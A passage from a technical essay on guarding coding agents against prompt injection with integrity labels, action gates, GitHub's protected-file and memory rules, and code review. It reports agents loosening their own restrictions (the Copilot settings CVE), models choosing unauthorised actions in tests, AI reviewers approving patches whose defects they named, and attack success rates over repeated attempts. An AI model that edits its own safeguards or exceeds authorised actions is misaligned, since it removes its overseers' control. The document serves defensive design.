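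Other tests in the paper show why the check belongs outside the model. When given a choice between an authorised and an unauthorised action, open-weight models chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 cases, and hosted models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 85 of 400. A prompt explaining the policy reduced these figures to 67 for the open-weight models and zero for the hosted ones. A project that relied on such a prompt would be counting on every future model to respond as well as the hosted ones did.

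### Twelve of 20 attacks, and all 20

CXI builds on earlier systems such as PACT, which tracks each argument of a tool call separately, as FIDES does. To see what the additional checks achieve, Santos-Grueiro ran partial versions of the gate against 20 attack cases.

| Version of the gate | Attacks stopped | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Argument-level provenance | 12 of 20 | Calls that nobody authorised; evidence that did not match the action |
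| Permissions for each field, no ledger | 10 of 20 | Calls that nobody authorised |
| Typed releases and a ledger, no field check | 8 of 20 | Releases reused in another field; substituted evidence; harmful contents such as patches |
| Full CXI | 20 of 20 | None |

Both the argument-level version and the full system allowed all six legitimate actions. In a smaller test on sandboxed code tasks, a gate that checked only request format admitted all six unsafe actions. The argument-level version still had one gap for a patch's contents and one for a retry, while CXI blocked all six.

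Santos-Grueiro tested an approximation of argument-level provenance and did not run PACT's code, so the 12 is not a score for PACT. The 20 cases also cover the kinds of failure that CXI's checks address, which gave the full system an advantage. They show that each check catches something the others miss, but they do not measure what share of real attacks a project would stop by adopting CXI.

For code, the gap that matters most concerns the patch's contents. Argument-level tracking can only mark the new code as untrusted, which is true of any fix for issue 212. The gate therefore needs another basis for its decision, which the exact-effect authorisation provides.

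### What an authorised patch can still get wrong

CXI shows that the patch that takes effect is the one the project authorised. Whether that patch is good depends on the validator, and the paper does not claim that validators are complete.

The validator for repository patches rejects changes outside the allowed paths, changes that disable automated tests, scripts that run on installation, attempts to write secrets and signs of network access. These rules would probably catch a crude attack, but they would not catch a parser fix that stops the crash by silently discarding the user's data, because that patch changes one allowed file, contains nothing suspicious and matches its authorisation exactly.

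In the paper's own audit, Santos-Grueiro checked 40 representative tasks that had passed the gate and found that 11 still needed follow-up review, for reasons such as missing regression tests or an installation script that somebody should have examined.

Writing the policy is also hard. A first audit of the evaluation's policies, which covered 24 sinks with 149 fields, found 18 problems, nine of them serious. Some policies left out contents that could change a system's behaviour, and others accepted approval written in ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro fixed the problems before the final results, but a project writing its own policy should expect to make similar mistakes.

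For the parser fix, a validator can confirm that the patch touches only src/parser.py and its tests, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the new code is right. CXI only admits or rejects an action, but it can treat a patch held for review as a request whose approval field is still empty. When a maintainer approves the patch, trusted code fills the field with a reference to that approval, valid only for this patch on this base commit. If the agent then pushes another commit, the approval no longer matches and the gate holds the patch again. The approval's reliability depends on how carefully the maintainer read the code.

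## Refusing tainted edits to configuration, dependencies and agent instructions

Holding a patch for review is safe only if the patch does nothing while it waits. The fix to src/parser.py meets that condition, but edits to workflow files, lock files and agent instructions often don't, because they can take effect before anyone reviews them, loosen the agent's own restrictions, or reach later sessions as trusted text. The example project's gate therefore refuses these edits, however small, when untrusted text helped shape them.

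### Edits that run before a merge

In Biba's model, an unmerged branch is a low-integrity object, so a tainted session may write to it. This is safe as long as nothing more trusted reads or runs the branch, but some files make that hard to guarantee.

GitHub's servers can run the commands in a workflow file as soon as someone opens a pull request, if administrators have switched off the approval step. Some projects' repositories also contain Git hooks, which are scripts that run on a developer's computer, for example before each commit. A maintainer reviewing the agent's branch could run an altered hook by downloading the branch, correcting a line and committing the change. A lock file takes effect when someone installs the project's packages. Automated tests usually start by installing them, and then run whatever code they contain.

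Review is also weaker for these files. A lock file can contain thousands of lines of addresses and digests, and a change to one address looks much like a routine update.

### Edits that loosen the agent's restrictions

CVE-2025-53773 was a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot running in a code editor. Untrusted text could lead Copilot to change its own editor settings so that it no longer asked the developer before running commands. An attacker could then run commands on the developer's computer. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

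The edit took effect without a pull request, so a gate on merging could not have stopped it. Biba's rule against writing to a higher integrity level would have applied when the edit was made. The settings decide what the agent may do without asking, so their integrity level must be at least that of the developer who chose them. A session that has read untrusted text is below that level.

A project can reasonably refuse such edits from untainted sessions too. Labels are sometimes wrong, for example when a maintainer pastes a stranger's text into a task. The confirmation prompt is then one of the few protections left, and an agent that can edit the prompt's settings can remove it.

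### Edits that later sessions follow

Many agents load an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Suppose one of these agents reads issue 212 and adds a line to AGENTS.md saying that parser changes don't need new tests. A maintainer merges the line along with the fix. In the next session, the agent loads the line at "merged", the highest integrity level, and treats it as the project's own instruction.

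Restarting the session clears its label but not the influence, which continues even if the maintainer deletes the issue. GitHub warns enterprises that one change to an instruction file, or to the list of outside services an agent can use, may affect many sessions and repositories. It advises them to require human review of such files.

### The files GitHub protects

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a list of protected files in three main groups, and checks the list whenever an agent asks to open a pull request or push to an existing one.

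| Group | Examples | How GitHub recognises them |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency manifests | package.json, go.mod, pyproject.toml, uv.lock | By file name, anywhere in the repository |
| Agent instruction files | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .claude/, .codex/ | By file name or folder, depending on the agent |
| Repository security configuration | .github/, .githooks/, .husky/, CODEOWNERS | Mostly by folder |

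By late May 2026, GitHub had also added common documentation files and every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. The folder rule covers .vscode/, where VS Code keeps a project's settings, as well as new hidden folders that an agent creates.

The list is a useful approximation, but a file's name does not always show when the file takes effect. GitHub's May list omitted dependency files for Rust and PHP, as well as Dockerfiles and Makefiles, which contain commands. The Python testing tool pytest automatically runs a file called conftest.py before the tests, but a list like this treats it as ordinary source code.

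Instruction files have a similar gap. One part of GitHub's reference lists both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as always protected. Another part says the system chooses which of these files to protect based on the agent that is running, which would leave CLAUDE.md unprotected when Copilot is running. A project whose developers use several agents should not assume that both files are always protected.

A project can avoid both problems with the allowed-files setting, which lists the only files an agent may change. If the list contains src/, tests/ and README.md, the job rejects an edit to anything else, even if GitHub's list omits it. A patch must also pass the separate protected-file check, so adding uv.lock to allowed-files does not by itself let an agent change it.

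The excluded-files setting removes matching files from the patch before the job receives it, so neither check applies to them. Edits to those files never reach the repository, so excluding them is safe, but it can mislead a reviewer. If a project excludes lock files, for example, the agent's parser fix arrives without the package update it may need, and the tests can then fail for no visible reason.

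### Four policies and an uncertain default

The protected-files setting determines what happens when a patch touches a file on the list.

Under "blocked", the job refuses the whole patch and lists the files that caused the refusal. It also cancels the run's remaining outputs that do not push code, so a comment explaining the bug to the reporter would not be posted either. The failure report includes a sample setting for switching to "fallback-to-issue", which a maintainer in a hurry may well copy.

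Under "fallback-to-issue", the job opens an issue with a warning and instructions for applying or rejecting the change by hand. According to GitHub's late-May text, the job does not push the branch, but according to an older GitHub text, it pushes the branch first. Not pushing is safer for files that can take effect on a branch.

Under "request_review", the job opens the pull request and adds a review that requests changes. According to a copy of GitHub's documentation hosted on DagsHub, such a review blocks merging only if the repository requires reviews and the reviewer has write access. Owners and administrators can merge anyway. The fourth policy, "allowed", removes the restriction.

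GitHub's documents disagree about which policy applies if a project doesn't choose one. Its reference gave "blocked" as the default in late May 2026, as did a copy from early June, but a documentation change from May gives "request_review". The June copy is weak evidence because its text seems older than the May one. For example, it lacks the rule on hidden folders. Since published pages can lag behind changes, "request_review" is probably the default now for new pull requests. Pushes to an existing pull request may have a different default, because GitHub's October specification refers to each operation's defaults separately.

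Neither version of the reference gives a reason for a change. A plausible reason is that "blocked" discards good work along with bad, while "request_review" leaves the patch where people can see it. For tainted edits, "request_review" is less safe because it creates a branch that someone may run. A project that relies on refusal should set "blocked" explicitly.

### The lock file and the workflow under each policy

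The table applies each policy to the two protected edits from issue 212, assuming the agent puts each one in its own pull request.

| Policy | uv.lock | .github/workflows/test.yml |
|---|---|---|
| blocked | Refused, with a failure report | Refused, with a failure report |
| fallback-to-issue | Waits in an issue | Waits in an issue |
| request_review | Pull request with changes requested | Push fails unless the project has granted a special permission |
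| allowed | Ordinary draft pull request | Push fails unless the project has granted a special permission |

The last column differs because GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, which a workflow's default token cannot have. To allow such changes, a project has to set up a GitHub App (an automation identity with its own permissions) and turn on the allow-workflows setting, which few projects would do by accident.

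None of the four policies uses integrity labels. "Blocked" refuses a package update whether the maintainer asked for it or a stranger suggested it, and "allowed" accepts it in both cases. The example project's decision table is more specific. It requires review for protected edits from an "approved" session and refuses them from a tainted one.

A project can approximate this today with two workflows. The first has an integrity floor of "approved" and sends protected edits to an issue. The second has a floor of "none", so that it can read strangers' reports, and its policy for protected edits is "blocked". Because each workflow's floor is fixed, it can be used in place of the label. The two workflows can share one definition because GitHub lets the calling workflow supply the policy. The system treats an unrecognised policy value as "blocked".

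Under the "fallback-to-issue" policy, the next agent could read a description of the held edit as approved text if the job opens the review issue from the github-actions account. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, lists that account among the recognised bots whose posts count as "approved". GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes a setting that adds chosen tags to these issues, so the project could use it to add its refusal tag and keep the issue at "none".

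A project that wants an agent to maintain one protected file can exempt it, but the exemption "uv.lock" covers every file of that name in the repository. Since the October specification, a leading slash limits an exemption to one exact path, so "/uv.lock" exempts only the file at the top level.

Repository rules can add a second check before a merge. According to GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025), a project can require approvals from named teams for particular files or folders. For example, it could require two approvals from its security team for any change to a workflow, whoever wrote it. The rule still applies if someone loosens the agent's settings, but it comes too late for an edit that has already run on a branch.

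### When the right fix is an upgrade

The reporter of issue 212 may be right that a newer package stops the crash. If the bug is in the package, refusing the lock file edit blocks the correct fix, and the agent may write a clumsy workaround in src/parser.py instead. If the package has a security flaw, delaying the update also leaves users exposed.

The project can refuse the agent's edit to uv.lock and still keep the useful part of the agent's work, which is a short claim such as "version 2.4 of this package fixes the crash". A maintainer can check that claim against the package's release notes, then run uv, the tool that writes uv.lock, to produce the new file from the project's own settings.

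If the maintainer had generated the lock file from the official package index, the backdoor in Trail of Bits' test would have failed, because the file would not have contained the doctored package's address.

A stranger can still influence which package the maintainer upgrades, so the maintainer should confirm that the project already uses the package and that the new version is an established release. This takes a few minutes per upgrade, which seems reasonable. On a project with hundreds of dependencies, the time adds up, and an automated updater with its own review process is better for routine upgrades.

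No tool like uv can generate the workflow edit, so a maintainer would have to write it by hand. Often the edit is unnecessary. If the agent only needs to run an extra parser test, it can usually add the test to a folder that the workflow already checks.

### What agents remember between runs

An agent's saved notes can also influence later sessions. Nobody normally reviews these notes, and they never appear in a pull request. GitHub stores the memory for each integrity level on a separate Git branch, and the October specification describes how a run uses these branches.

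1. Before the agent starts, the workflow looks for a saved cache. The cache's name begins with the run's integrity level and an eight-character digest of its policy, for example memory-approved-7e4d9f12. The level is the workflow's floor, or "none" if it has no policy.
2. If the cache contains no Git repository, the workflow creates one with four branches, from "merged" down to "none".
3. The workflow switches to the branch for the run's own level and merges in every branch above it. If a merge fails, the run stops.
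4. The agent reads and writes plain files and doesn't need to know that Git is involved.
5. When the agent finishes, even after a failure, the workflow commits the changes to the branch for the run's level and saves the cache.

Suppose a triage workflow with a floor of "none" reads issue 212 and notes that newer packages fix parser crashes. The workflow saves the note on the "none" branch. A repair workflow at "approved" never merges that branch, so the note cannot cause it to upgrade any packages.

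The policy digest changes when maintainers change whom they trust. If they block the account behind issue 212, the next run finds no cache under the new name. It starts without any of the earlier notes, which removes those the account's posts may have shaped along with the harmless ones.

### Why the write rule is Biba's

The danger is a violation of Biba's rule, though GitHub calls it a Bell-LaPadula "write-up" violation. Biba allows a session s to write to an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), where il is the integrity level. Here s is the triage run, at "none", and o is the notes that runs at "merged" rely on. The write would require merged ≤ none, which is false, so Biba forbids it.

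Bell-LaPadula allows a subject s to write to an object o if sl(s) ≤ sl(o). Replacing secrecy levels with integrity levels turns the condition into none ≤ merged, which is true, so the write is allowed. The same substitution reverses the result for every operation on the notes.

| Operation | Biba's strict policy | Bell-LaPadula, using the same levels | GitHub's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "none" session writes to "merged" notes | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
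| "merged" session reads "none" notes | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "none" session reads "merged" notes | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "merged" session writes to "none" notes | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

GitHub's memory matches Biba in the first three rows and is stricter in the fourth. The wrong name doesn't harm GitHub's design, but a developer who took it literally and implemented Bell-LaPadula would allow the write that GitHub wants to stop. GitHub's term "read-down" is also confusing, because it refers to trusted notes flowing down to less trusted runs, which is reading up in Biba's terms.

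### Weak points in the memory design

The October specification's own rules leave some gaps. A run that finds no cache under its own name can fall back to any cache whose name starts with "memory-". GitHub included this fallback for caches that predate the scheme and plans to remove it. But the new names also start with "memory-", so a first run at "approved" could restore a cache that a "none" run saved.

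The branches should still protect the "approved" run, because it does not merge the "none" branch. But this only works if the earlier session left the other branches alone, and the Git repository sits inside the folder where the agent keeps its notes. GitHub acknowledges that a compromised runner, the machine that executes the job, could alter the repository directly.

The fallback would also match old, unlabelled caches, although GitHub says they will never match the new names. Importing their files at "none" instead of "merged" would be safer.

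Removing the fallback would mostly end the sharing that the branches allow. Without the fallback, each level would have only its own cache, so a "none" run would find no notes from higher levels to merge.

The merge order also works against GitHub's intention. The workflow merges the most trusted branch first and resolves each conflict in favour of the incoming branch. For a run at "unapproved", the "approved" notes come last, so they override any "merged" notes they conflict with. Merging in the opposite order would fix this.

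The policy digest covers the floor, the blocked users and the accessible repositories, but its fields for trusted users and trusted bots are always empty. If a project removes someone from its list of trusted users, the digest stays the same, and later runs at the same level keep reading notes that the person's posts may have shaped. The project should then delete the cache by hand.

Agents can also keep notes in a comment on an issue or pull request. GitHub limits the size, format and permissions of these comments and has a detector model examine them, but its rules do not mention integrity levels. A "none" run could therefore pass tainted text to an "approved" run through a shared comment. The simplest protection is to give no writable memory to workflows that read strangers' posts. For the cache, GitHub has a restore-only setting that lets a run read notes without saving any.

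## What it takes to raise a label: review, tests and merging

The fix for issue 212 keeps the label "none" until someone with authority over the project decides to trust it. Information flow researchers call this decision "endorsement", which means treating data as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. The tracking rules can only keep or lower a label, so raising one always requires an endorsement, which an attacker will try to influence.

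### When an endorsement is safe

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) worked out two conditions for safe endorsement in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* and built them into a small programming language that rejects programs that violate them.

One condition is that the attacker must not control the decision. If a program endorses a value whenever some untrusted input equals "yes", whoever writes that input has the power to endorse. The context, meaning everything that influenced whether the program reached this step, must therefore be at least as trusted as the new label:

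il(context) ≥ il(new label).

The other condition is that whoever supplied the data must have been able to read it. Cecchetti and colleagues explain this with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer, and both bids have a label so secret that neither bidder can read either one. Bob can still define a bid as "Alice's bid plus one". The secrecy rules allow this, because the result is as secret as the number it came from. Once the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, Bob wins at the lowest possible price without ever having seen Alice's bid. If each bidder can read only their own bid, the rules stop Bob from using Alice's. An endorsement that meets this condition is called transparent. In simplified form, x qualifies only if

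writers(x) ⊆ readers(x).

Issue 212 meets this condition because the reporter can read everything in a public project. It would not meet the condition if the agent had also read a private repository. The patch might then contain private material that the reporter had steered the agent towards without seeing it, and a reviewer who treated the patch as an outsider's suggestion would be wrong about where it came from.

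Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, show what a project gains by controlling these steps. Programmers who use information flow tools usually check only the statements that raise integrity or release secrets. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that this is enough for programs that pass their type checker. For every real attacker Aᵣ there is a much weaker attacker Aᵢ such that

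⟦p | Aᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦p | Aᵢ⟧,

which means that program p behaves the same way with either of them. The weaker attacker can interfere only where the program endorses something, and can learn only where the program releases something.

The proof covers a small language with variables and loops, and a repository full of agents and scripts is much messier. Still, a project can list every place where a label can rise and audit those places first. Besides the merge button, the list will include the short answers that FIDES and APPA can be set to trust, CXI's typed releases and GitHub's approval labels.

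### Endorsement inside an agent's program

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, add an endorse instruction to the LLMbda calculus, their formal model of agent programs. Its effect on integrity is

il(result) = min(il(context), il(target)).

If an agent builds code from untrusted text, that code runs in an untrusted context. Any endorse instruction in it therefore produces an untrusted result, whatever target the code specifies.

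This protection no longer applies once an earlier step has endorsed the untrusted text. Code built from that text then runs in a trusted context, and its own endorsements take full effect, so one mistaken endorsement can lead to many more.

To prevent such chains, Garby and colleagues define a wrapper called robust_endorse. Model-generated code may use only the wrapper, not the raw instruction. The wrapper adds a permanent mark to each value it endorses, and stops the program if the value already has one. The mark also lets policy checks tell endorsed data apart from data that was trusted from the start.

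Issue 212 could start a chain like this if a maintainer marks it as safe for the agent to read. The issue rises to "approved", and the session that reads it stays at "approved". Under the example project's gate, the parser fix then goes through without a hold, and the edit to uv.lock gets a review instead of a refusal. The maintainer only meant to let an agent read a bug report, but has in effect cleared code that nobody has seen. If the issue had a stamp that passed to every edit it shaped, the gate could still hold those edits. The project should not copy the other half of the wrapper, the ban on a second endorsement, because reviewing the patch is a second endorsement and the more important one.

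A second wrapper, bounded_endorse, endorses only values from a fixed list. With n values on the list, an attacker can influence one endorsement by at most log₂ n bits, as with APPA's fixed answer formats. The wrapper endorses a copy of the untrusted value, checks the copy against the list, and keeps it only if it is there. Any other value passes through still untrusted. Checking the untrusted value before endorsing it would let it influence the program's context, and the endorsement would then have no effect.

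No list of allowed values can cover a patch. Garby and colleagues ran into the same limit with their banking agent, which endorses account numbers and payment amounts that it reads from files. They justify this by the user's delegation, since someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. A maintainer who asks an agent to deal with issue 212 has delegated writing a fix, but accepting the fix is a separate decision. Garby and colleagues also give no formal account of what either wrapper guarantees, and they leave a proof of the log₂ n bound to future work.

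### Conditions for a code review

None of these papers is about code review, but their conditions suggest what a review needs before it can raise a label.

The reviewer has to see the exact content that the project will merge. A gate can check this with the tree digest in the commit record.

The reviewer also has to see the untrusted text that shaped the patch. For example, a parser fix that skips one unusual kind of input may look sensible in the diff. A reviewer who also reads the issue can ask whether fixing the reported crash requires that skip, or whether it is there only because a stranger wanted it. The agent's own summary can't replace that text, because the agent wrote it in the tainted session.

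This partly conflicts with the rule that an attacker must not control the decision, because the stranger's text may also persuade the reviewer. Reading the diff before the issue seems a reasonable compromise.

The reviewer should not be the person who launched the agent. That person has already judged the issue harmless and probably expects a particular fix. In Trail of Bits' test, the issue looked like a request for translations, so a maintainer who assigned it to the agent for that reason would have opened the pull request expecting translations. GitHub already enforces this rule for Copilot cloud agent on projects that require approvals.

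Many open-source projects have only one maintainer and cannot meet this last condition. The maintainer could instead reproduce the crash and write a test for it before looking at the agent's patch. That provides at least one piece of evidence that didn't come from the agent.

### GitHub's ways of raising a level

GitHub Agentic Workflows derives an item's starting level from its author and location, as described earlier. GitHub then provides several ways to raise it.

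| Mechanism | New level | Who can use it | What the published rule checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval label, such as "human-reviewed" | At least approved | Any person or workflow able to add the label | Whether the item has the label |
| Thumbs-up or heart reaction | Approved | Accounts at "approved" or above, unless the project changes the minimum | The level of the account that reacted |
| List of trusted users | At least approved | Whoever controls the workflow's settings or the shared list | The author's account name |
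| Merging | Merged | Whoever can merge, including automation | Whether the merge happened |

Reactions affect an item's level only if the project turns them on. They can also lower it, and by default a thumbs-down or "confused" reaction sets the item to "none". An approval label can't raise the level of an item from a blocked user.

The reaction rule checks who is endorsing, but an approval label works no matter who attached it. GitHub Agentic Workflows can let agents add labels to issues. If a triage workflow has a floor of "none" and may add any label the project uses, it could read issue 212 and then raise it to "approved". In the LLMbda calculus, an endorsement from such a tainted context would have no effect. A project should make sure that no workflow that reads strangers' posts can add its approval labels.

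People use a thumbs-up reaction to mean "I have this bug too" or "thanks", and a maintainer may forget that on this project it also lets an agent read the text.

Labels and reactions don't seem to be tied to a specific version of the text. The steps GitHub lists for computing a level don't include checking whether the author has edited the text since the label or reaction was added. The reporter could rewrite issue 212 after a maintainer approved it, and under the published steps the new text would still count as "approved". Storing a digest of the text with the approval would fix this, because any edit would then invalidate the approval.

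### What "merged" means when nobody merges by hand

Merging raises any author's work to the top level of GitHub's scale, above even a new comment from the project's own maintainers. This makes sense if every merge follows a careful review, because the code has then passed the project's main check.

Some projects merge a pull request automatically once its tests pass, so "merged" may mean only that the tests passed. If the parser fix is merged this way, its label rises from "none" to the highest level without anyone deciding to trust it, and every later session treats the code as fully trusted.

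GitHub lets each project decide whether a workflow's automatic merges need a review, but an agent's own merges can never reach the default branch. However, GitHub's definition of "merged" covers merged pull requests as well as commits on the default branch. Taken literally, this means an agent that merges a pull request into a staging branch would raise the pull request, including its description, to the top level for the next agent that reads it. GitHub may have a check that its published rules leave out.

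A safer rule would label a commit "merged" only if a person with authority had approved that exact version, and otherwise keep the level in its commit record. The main branch would then contain code at several levels, which is awkward but accurate.

### Approvals that outlast what they covered

An approval can also go stale while the approved file stays the same. For example, a maintainer might read all of .github/workflows/test.yml and approve it. If the workflow runs a script stored elsewhere in the repository, anyone who changes that script changes what the workflow does, but the approved file still matches its digest.

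Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often a commit changes other files that an approved file's run reads but not the approved file itself. In each of 20 public repositories, Hossen chose a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and worked out by hand which other repository files its run reads, called the run's authority set. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. A check on the approved file alone would have missed all 296, which were ordinary development commits with no attacker involved.

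The share varied widely, from 1 of 24 commits for generated files to 145 of 184 for deployment settings. Hossen also chose repositories whose workflows depend on other files, so the average for all projects could be much lower. The result still shows that the problem arises in normal work.

Write A for the authority set and S for the files an approval covers. Hossen calls an approval sound if

S ⊇ A

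and exact if S = A. An approval tied to a whole commit is always sound, but any later change ends it, even a typo fix in the README. For a pull request this is the right choice, because a reviewer approves one version and the project merges that version. It does not work for standing approvals, such as a rule that lets an agent run a certain command for weeks. Hossen estimates that tying those to the authority set would mean asking again on about one commit in ten.

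Finding A is the difficult part. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to produce approval records. The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records and covered every file on the audited list in 59. But they chose up to five different sets of files for the same task, and two records for a deployment left out all the files that defined it, with no sign that anything was missing. Hossen recommends that the checker do the hashing and not rely on the agent for the list of files. The deployment tool, for example, may keep a record of what it loads.

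### How much human review happens

A gate can require an approval but can't verify that the approver read the code. The best recent evidence on this is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

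The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

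By the end, roughly a third of pull requests had no human review, and only about one in five had any written sign of a reviewer's judgement, though a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting. If this company had used GitHub's scale, every merged pull request would have had the top label.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet. This matters more for integrity than for ordinary quality, because a planted flaw is meant to go unnoticed and would rarely lead to a revert.

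The study supports its conclusion about productivity by comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI. Its review figures, however, are only simple trends at one company that was unusually keen on AI. The developers were also employees working on the company's own product, so the figures show how thinly reviewers can spread their attention, but not how reviewers treat a stranger's text.

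*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public AI-related repositories. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

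*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates human reviews from automated ones. About 71% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample had a review, but in 58% of those, only other agents had reviewed. That leaves about 30% of all agent-written pull requests with a recorded human review. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Maintainers may also have read changes without commenting, so the share of pull requests that a human looked at is probably higher.

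People who do review agent-written code seem to take it seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

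### Defects that get merged

These studies measure review activity, which does not show what reviewers missed. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They started with 33,596 agent-written pull requests from public repositories with more than 100 stars, picked out candidates by keyword, and had a language model confirm which were about security, leaving 675. They then ran Semgrep, which searches code for known patterns of weakness, on the project before and after each change.

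Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new weakness, with a median of three. Inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can use to slow a program down, made up 36% of the findings. Flaws that let someone run their own commands made up another 13%. Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 (52.4%), and Rabbi and colleagues report that these included many flawed changes.

This is worrying because these pull requests were about security, where one would expect reviewers to be most careful. But some Semgrep warnings are harmless, and the tool misses flaws that fit no known pattern. The study has no matching group of human-written changes, so it cannot show whether agents do worse than people. Its data end in August 2025, and agents have improved since then.

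### What passing tests can show

Tests cost less than reviewers, but a passing test run should not be enough to raise the label, because a test checks only the behaviour its author thought of. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, found that repair agents can produce patches that pass all of a project's tests and still contain exploitable vulnerabilities.

It also matters who wrote the tests. If the agent fixes the parser and adds a test in the same session, both have the label "none", so passing that test is no reason to raise the fix's label. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI-generated tests that run and pass still catch fewer faults than human-written ones. A maintainer's existing tests are better evidence because the stranger had no part in them. Passing them shows that the patch has not broken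 what they cover, and a project can sensibly require this before anyone spends time on a review. The patch could still do something else that the tests don't check.

### Whether an AI reviewer can clear a patch

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether, because an agent can keep the whole file, the tests and the project's history in view while a person reads a diff, and because it works equally carefully at any hour. According to *Vibe Coding*, the developer Daniel Stenberg reported in February 2026 that the curl project had fixed more than a hundred issues found by AI tools, though he stressed that people still had to filter and assess the findings.

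*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments that tested AI reviewers on five short Python functions at a time, each with one planted bug. Claude caught every textbook mistake, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. For bugs that broke only a convention not stated in the code, such as how insurers count the days in a year, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. The samples are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a reviewer can't check code against a rule it has never seen.

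Models also miss flaws in their own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. When asked to look for security problems, the models recognised 70 and missed 19. All 89 were vulnerable, so the test didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

A reviewer's verdict can also be worse than its written review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Claude Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those cases its review named the defect. The model may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour the patch got wrong. A gate that uses only the "approve" or "reject" verdict would have discarded those 16 findings.

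Too many comments can also be a problem. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that maintainers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Many of the AI comments on the abandoned pull requests gave the author little to act on. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the reviews did not necessarily cause the gap.

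AI reviewers will probably get much better at this, but better detection does not settle whether their approval should raise a label. Like GitHub's threat detector, an AI reviewer has to read the tainted parser fix to judge it. If it also reads issue 212, it reads the stranger's own words. Under the session rule, its verdict then has the label "none", and an endorsement from that context has no effect. Hiding the issue from the reviewer doesn't help much, because the patch's code, comments and description all come from the session that read it.

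bounded_endorse limits how much information an answer itself contains. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" is a single bit, so it fits within that limit, but the bit decides whether a patch of any length reaches the main branch. An attacker who can influence it can therefore get the whole patch merged.

An AI reviewer can still safely hold or reject a patch. If a stranger's text tricks it into rejecting a good fix, the project loses some time, but a maintainer can overrule it. Tricking it into approving a bad patch has no effect as long as its approval can't raise the label. The company that He and colleagues studied took a riskier approach late in the period and began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

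A human reviewer has also read the stranger's text and may be persuaded by it, so the session rule, applied strictly, would taint the human's verdict too. Human approval counts because the project has given that person authority and can hold them responsible for using it. A project could give a model the same authority, but it would then rely on the model to resist the text under review, and a stranger can test many versions of that text on a copy of the model before filing the issue.

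## How well Biba-style rules fit software development

*Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (Lipner, 1982) reports that several military systems had used security labels with "reasonable success", meaning that people accepted the systems and could do useful work without the controls getting too much in their way. Biba's rules have to meet the same standard in software development, where maintainers are short of time and much of an agent's work starts with a stranger's report.

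### The case for the rules

A gate that compares labels makes the same decision however persuasive the text is, whereas an attack on a model is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models probably do better, but a stranger can keep filing issues, and each one gets the same label.

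The gate also doesn't have to recognise malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's input for part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the command's structure before adding the input, not by detecting malicious input better. Ordinary language has no such fixed structure, so for agents the check has to sit outside the model, where an action takes effect. Whether or not its author is honest, issue 212 gets the label "none" and the gate holds the parser fix.

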